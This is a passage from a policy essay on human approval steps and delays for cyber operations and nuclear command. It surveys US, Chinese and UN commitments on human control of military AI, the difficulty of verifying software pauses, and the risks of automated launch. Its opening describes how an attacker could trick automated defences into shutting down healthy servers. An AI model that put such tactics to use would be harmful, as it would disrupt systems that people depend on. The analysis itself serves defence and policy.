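An attacker who knows the rule can exploit both halves of it. They can exploit the fast half by making a healthy server look infected, so that the defender's own software shuts it down. This requires only enough access to set off an alarm. Defenders can make it harder by setting higher thresholds for vital servers and adding a check from a second tool that looks for different signs.

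The slow half gives the attacker a safe period outside the victim's network. If only office staff can approve a disruption, an attack that starts at five on Friday afternoon has 64 hours before anyone returns at nine on Monday. Weekends mattered in both 2026 cases. The Hugging Face intrusion ran over a weekend, and Australian staff who read OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon did not begin checking the flaw until Monday. A duty officer with authority to approve disruption would shorten the wait while keeping the approval step.

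If an intruder starts copying data within four minutes, even a quick approval will come too late to protect it, so defenders have to rely on containment. As long as containment works, they lose little by pausing before disruption. The pause does more harm when the attack doesn't depend on access to the victim's network, as when thousands of hijacked machines flood a website with traffic. Filtering the traffic helps for a while, but the website's owner may need the government or an internet provider to act against the machines themselves within hours.

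By the time officials approve an operation against a server, the attacker may have abandoned it and an ordinary customer may have rented the same IP address. Each approval should therefore expire after a short time, and the operator should check the target again just before acting.

### Approval by rote

A confirmation step can satisfy every written procedure without checking anything. The new program for private companies has this weakness. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) encourages participating companies to gather information about criminal groups and propose operations against them. An official who reviews a proposal may therefore see only evidence chosen by a company that may want the work. According to Snell & Wilmer's *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Private Sector Participation*,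 the required procedures cover identifying the target, reviewing the operation and coordinating between agencies. The review's effectiveness depends largely on whether someone without a stake in the proposal has to confirm the target independently.

Officials are more likely to approve proposals by rote when they have many to review. Those who handle two a month can ask who else uses a server, but they will probably stop asking if AI lets companies submit 50 a day. Limiting the number of proposals per reviewer would protect this check better than setting a minimum review time for each one.

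Supervisors can also test whether reviewers are paying attention. They could slip proposals with a known flaw into the queue, such as one that targets a hospital's server, and count how many the reviewers reject. In 20 such tests, a reviewer who catches only half of the flaws on average has about a one in 5,000 chance of rejecting 18 or more, so a score that high would be good evidence that the reviewer is checking. The planted proposals would have to be hard to recognize, and someone must make sure that they never reach the people who would carry them out.

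## Promises of human control and whether a delay can be verified

Nearly all the promises that governments have made about humans and military AI require a person to take part, but none sets a minimum time for that person to think or requires evidence from a source independent of the AI system. An official who approved every cyber operation by rote would therefore satisfy most of these promises.

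### What the texts require

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes. It commits the United States to keeping "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the crews who assess a warning as well as those who launch missiles. Chris McGuire, a former official who proposed the idea at the White House in 2021, recalled that Pentagon staff found it strange and let it through almost because they had bigger concerns. Britain and France adopted versions later in 2022. The Trump administration has decided against a formal posture review of its own, so it is unclear how much force the promise still has.

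Congress's version, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, is narrower. Under it, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. This covers what happens after the president decides, so if an AI system's false alarm persuaded a president to order a launch, the crews who turned their keys would satisfy it. The section is titled a "Sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress normally uses that label for opinions rather than duties.

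Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision ensures human control over the final authorization. That claim seems too strong, because the provision relies on the word "should". Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stricter law that would deny federal money to fully autonomous nuclear command systems. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, calls such a law essential but insufficient, because it would not address automation bias or shrinking decision times.

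Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers this in one sentence. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both summaries was a win, but he would not call it an agreement.

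By the American account, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends to conventional war, but requiring a human to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human control.

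The two governments' accounts also match less well than in 2024. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants AI always to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

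The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons in general but not cyber capabilities. ARI considers its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak. The directive also sets a time limit on the weapon, which must finish its attack within the period its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Asking for input is a confirmation step, but it applies only when an attack departs from the plan.

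In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command that called for human control and oversight. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not binding.

| Text | Requires a person? | Minimum time? | Independent evidence? | What would still comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, from warning to launch | No | No | An officer who confirms every AI alarm without checking it |
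| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Yes, to an "appropriate" degree | No | No, though weapons need testing before use | Instant approval of a recommended target |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Yes, in deciding to use nuclear weapons | No | No | A president who decides in a minute on an AI summary |
| US defense act for fiscal 2025 | Yes, in carrying out the president's decision | No | No | Crews who launch after an AI false alarm |
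| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Ignoring it, since it is not binding |
| US-China understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | Yes, in launching major operations | No | No | One approval for a list of 1,000 targets |

The five-second rule that ARI proposed would at least set a time, but Congress has not adopted it.

One human approval could also cover many later actions by machines. Vaddi imagines a president approving a strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the individual targets. He notes that the United States has no such nuclear weapons now and that he is thinking decades ahead. McGuire would require a human decision for the first use of a nuclear weapon, but expects AI to make many decisions after that. In a war that begins with a limited nuclear strike, the promise of human control might therefore no longer apply just when leaders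 are trying to stop the escalation.

Requiring independent evidence would probably improve these texts more than requiring a minimum delay. Negotiators could add a sentence to the 2024 statement that commits both countries never to use nuclear weapons in response to a warning that rests only on an AI system's output. A minimum delay would be harder to agree on because the right length depends on the sensors and on how far away the missile is.

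### Why nobody can inspect a pause

Inspectors and satellites can check whether a country has removed its warheads, but a pause in software has no outward signs. Suppose Russia promised that its command software would hold any AI-generated alarm for five minutes, while officers checked it against radar, before passing it to the General Staff. An American inspector would have to establish several things:

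- The code contains the pause. The inspector would need to read it, and governments rarely share such code because a rival might find a weakness in it.
- The command computers actually run that code.
- No other program or telephone line carries the alarm around the pause.
- Nobody changes the code after the inspector leaves. A technician could turn five minutes into zero by editing one number.

The last problem also undermined the 1994 promise to aim missiles at the ocean. Cryptography can solve part of it. Russia could hand over a hash, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anybody alters it, and inspectors could return later to check that the running copy still matches. A match would show that the software is the same, but not what it does or whether there is a second computer in the next room.

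A physical timer wired into the launch equipment would be easier to verify, since inspectors could test it once, seal it and check the seal on later visits. Russia and the United States would first have to let each other's inspectors back into their missile sites and also admit them to command posts, which are probably more sensitive.

Confirmation steps are even harder to verify than software pauses. An inspector could see two signatures in a logbook but could not tell whether the second officer had looked at the radar. A government can test its own officers with planted errors, but a rival has little reason to trust the published scores. Even if no one intends to cheat, officers may stop checking after the AI system has been right a thousand times in a row, and the written procedure the two governments agreed on would not reveal the change.

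### What governments can do instead

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several measures could help do this without software inspections.

A unilateral declaration, such as Washington's 2022 promise, is the easiest kind of promise to make. Officials can cite it when they object to a risky project inside their own government. It gives a rival much weaker assurance, because Washington could abandon it in secret. A binding treaty would make cheating more politically damaging. But at UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, governments left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

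Officers from each government could also explain to the other side what evidence a warning needs before it reaches the president, and who can stop it on the way. They would not have to reveal the code or the exact thresholds. Their explanations might be false, but visiting officers could ask follow-up questions and check the answers for inconsistencies. Guerra reports that Beijing's preconditions, including American concessions on Taiwan, had stalled progress beyond the 2024 statement. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that could include these exchanges. However, the declaration has no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

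Agreements to announce missile launches in advance have an advantage over promises about software, because every launch tests them. If a rocket goes up without notice, the other country knows at once that its rival broke the agreement. Advance notice also gives officers something specific to check while they wait for radar.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews that cover AI. It defines a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that a country's own nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The article also questions what human control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up. Reviewers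 can no longer assume that systems behave as designed or that testing will reveal how they fail.

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of Strategic Command, who in March 2026 called AI "integral" to the command's mission. Kimball cautions that speed may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of final decisions. A useful review would therefore trace a warning from the sensor to the president and mark every point where a model has filtered or summarized it. Reviewers could also replay old false alarms, including some in which the AI's output supports the error, and count how many the officers catch.

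A country benefits from a fail-safe review even if its rivals never hold one. Because the findings would list the country's weaknesses, they would have to stay mostly secret, so a review reassures other countries only a little. Governments could still tell each other that they had held a review, who ran it and which questions it covered.

Crisis communication links can supply new information during a pause. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A link is only useful if somebody answers, and in February 2023 Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments could agree on a maximum time for answering and test it with unannounced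 calls. Both could then verify the time limit, and planners would know how long a pause must last for a call to be useful.

### The case for removing the person

Some governments may want to rule out any delay. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could make nuclear threats more credible. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate with its own is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a machine will carry it out regardless, the leader's reluctance no longer protects the target. Any pause that lets a person reconsider would restore that protection and weaken the threat.

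Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on more than 100 members of the British Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens at least one nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people controlled the weapons, while others read that a computer would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat than the human-controlled one, and MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated.

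The evidence from the public is much firmer than that from the MPs. If half of 1,000 people read each version, chance alone would almost never produce a 13-point gap. With about 50 MPs reading each version, chance would produce a gap of nine points or more roughly a third of the time. On average, the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have backed down because they were less sure of the risk and because nobody can bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest, and most respondents did not change their views.

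Respondents also had to accept that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its rivals. It could hardly publish the code, and leaders are known to dislike giving up control. It could also bluff by claiming that a computer was in charge while keeping a person in the decision, which weakens the case for real automation. A promised pause is hard to trust because it is hard to verify, and for the same reason a coercive leader could secretly keep a pause and get much of the leverage of automation without the danger.

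### What Perimeter did

Defenders of automation have a historical precedent in Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz write that it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official operating it. In the usual account, leaders first had to switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors then checked for the light, shock waves and radiation of actual explosions, and officers in a protected bunker decided whether to launch the command rockets.

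If that account is right, a false radar track alone could not have set off Perimeter, because the system required both a person and physical evidence of an explosion. That is more than the recent promises of human control require. Perimeter may even have made waiting easier for Soviet leaders, who could expect retaliation if they died before giving an order. The danger was an unusual combination of events, such as a nuclear accident during a communications failure, which would have left a junior officer to decide with nobody to call.

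Perimeter was therefore a fairly cautious answer to the fear of losing the country's leaders. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand for the same reason. The computer in the British survey would be much more dangerous because it would start a nuclear war in response to a conventional operation, with no human check.

### When the machine is wrong

NORAD held six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983, which roughly suggests that such a computer might face a serious false alarm about 0.86 times a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one during a 30-day standoff is about 7%. A machine that launched on every such alarm would therefore add about a 7% risk of accidental nuclear war, in return for perhaps a nine-point increase in the opponent's willingness to back down. No government should accept that trade, although a leader who expects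 to lose power after a defeat might.

Modern sensors may produce fewer serious false alarms than those of 1980, but a NATO intervention is much harder to define than a missile launch. The computer would have to classify an exercise, a stray drone or a convoy of medical supplies, with few real examples to learn from. Schwartz and Horowitz add that hackers, including a third party that wanted the two sides to fight, could try to trigger the system. A crisis link would help little, because the officer who answered could not call off the launch.

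They recommend that threatened countries strengthen their ability to retaliate, prepare for automated threats in wargames and consider announcing sanctions against any state that builds such a system. They also propose a multilateral ban on automated launch, which signatories would write into domestic law. They concede that compliance may be impossible to verify.

### Delays worth adopting alone

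A country should adopt a delay alone, without verification, if the delay is worthwhile even when its rival stays at full speed. The rival's readiness mainly affects the risk that waiting will leave the country unable to respond to a real attack. If the delay is worthwhile only when the rival slows down too, the country needs a promise it can trust.

An invented example shows how much trust that takes. Suppose a delay is worth 3 units to a country in avoided mistakes. It costs 1 unit if the rival also delays and 6 if the rival secretly does not. If v is the chance that the rival keeps its promise, the delay is worthwhile when

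v × 1 + (1 − v) × 6 < 3, so v > 60%.

Regular inspections of removed warheads might justify that much confidence. A promise about a rival's software probably would not.

| Delay | Alone or reciprocal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an AI system's assessment until an officer has judged the sensor data | Alone | It catches the country's own errors and leaves its weapons as ready as before |
| A second analyst before boarding a ship or striking a fixed target | Alone | The target will usually still be there |
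| Human approval before a disruptive cyber operation | Alone | Containment protects the network in the meantime |
| Refusing to automate nuclear launch | Alone, if enough weapons and communications would survive an attack | People would still be able to order retaliation |
| Slowing silo missiles | Alone for a country with submarines hidden at sea, otherwise reciprocal | A country that relies on silos could lose its deterrent |
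| Keeping missile submarines far from a rival's coast | Partly useful alone, better if reciprocal | It gives the rival's leaders more time, but only if they believe it |
| A pause before automated forces fire in a standoff | Alone on patrol, reciprocal once fighting is likely | An enemy could attack during the pause |

Most of the delays that a country can adopt alone are ones that other countries could not verify. The United States and China therefore have little reason to spend years negotiating over software pauses, or to wait for each other before adopting them. Their negotiators would do better to work on launch notices and on how quickly each side must answer a crisis call, because a broken promise on either would soon be obvious.
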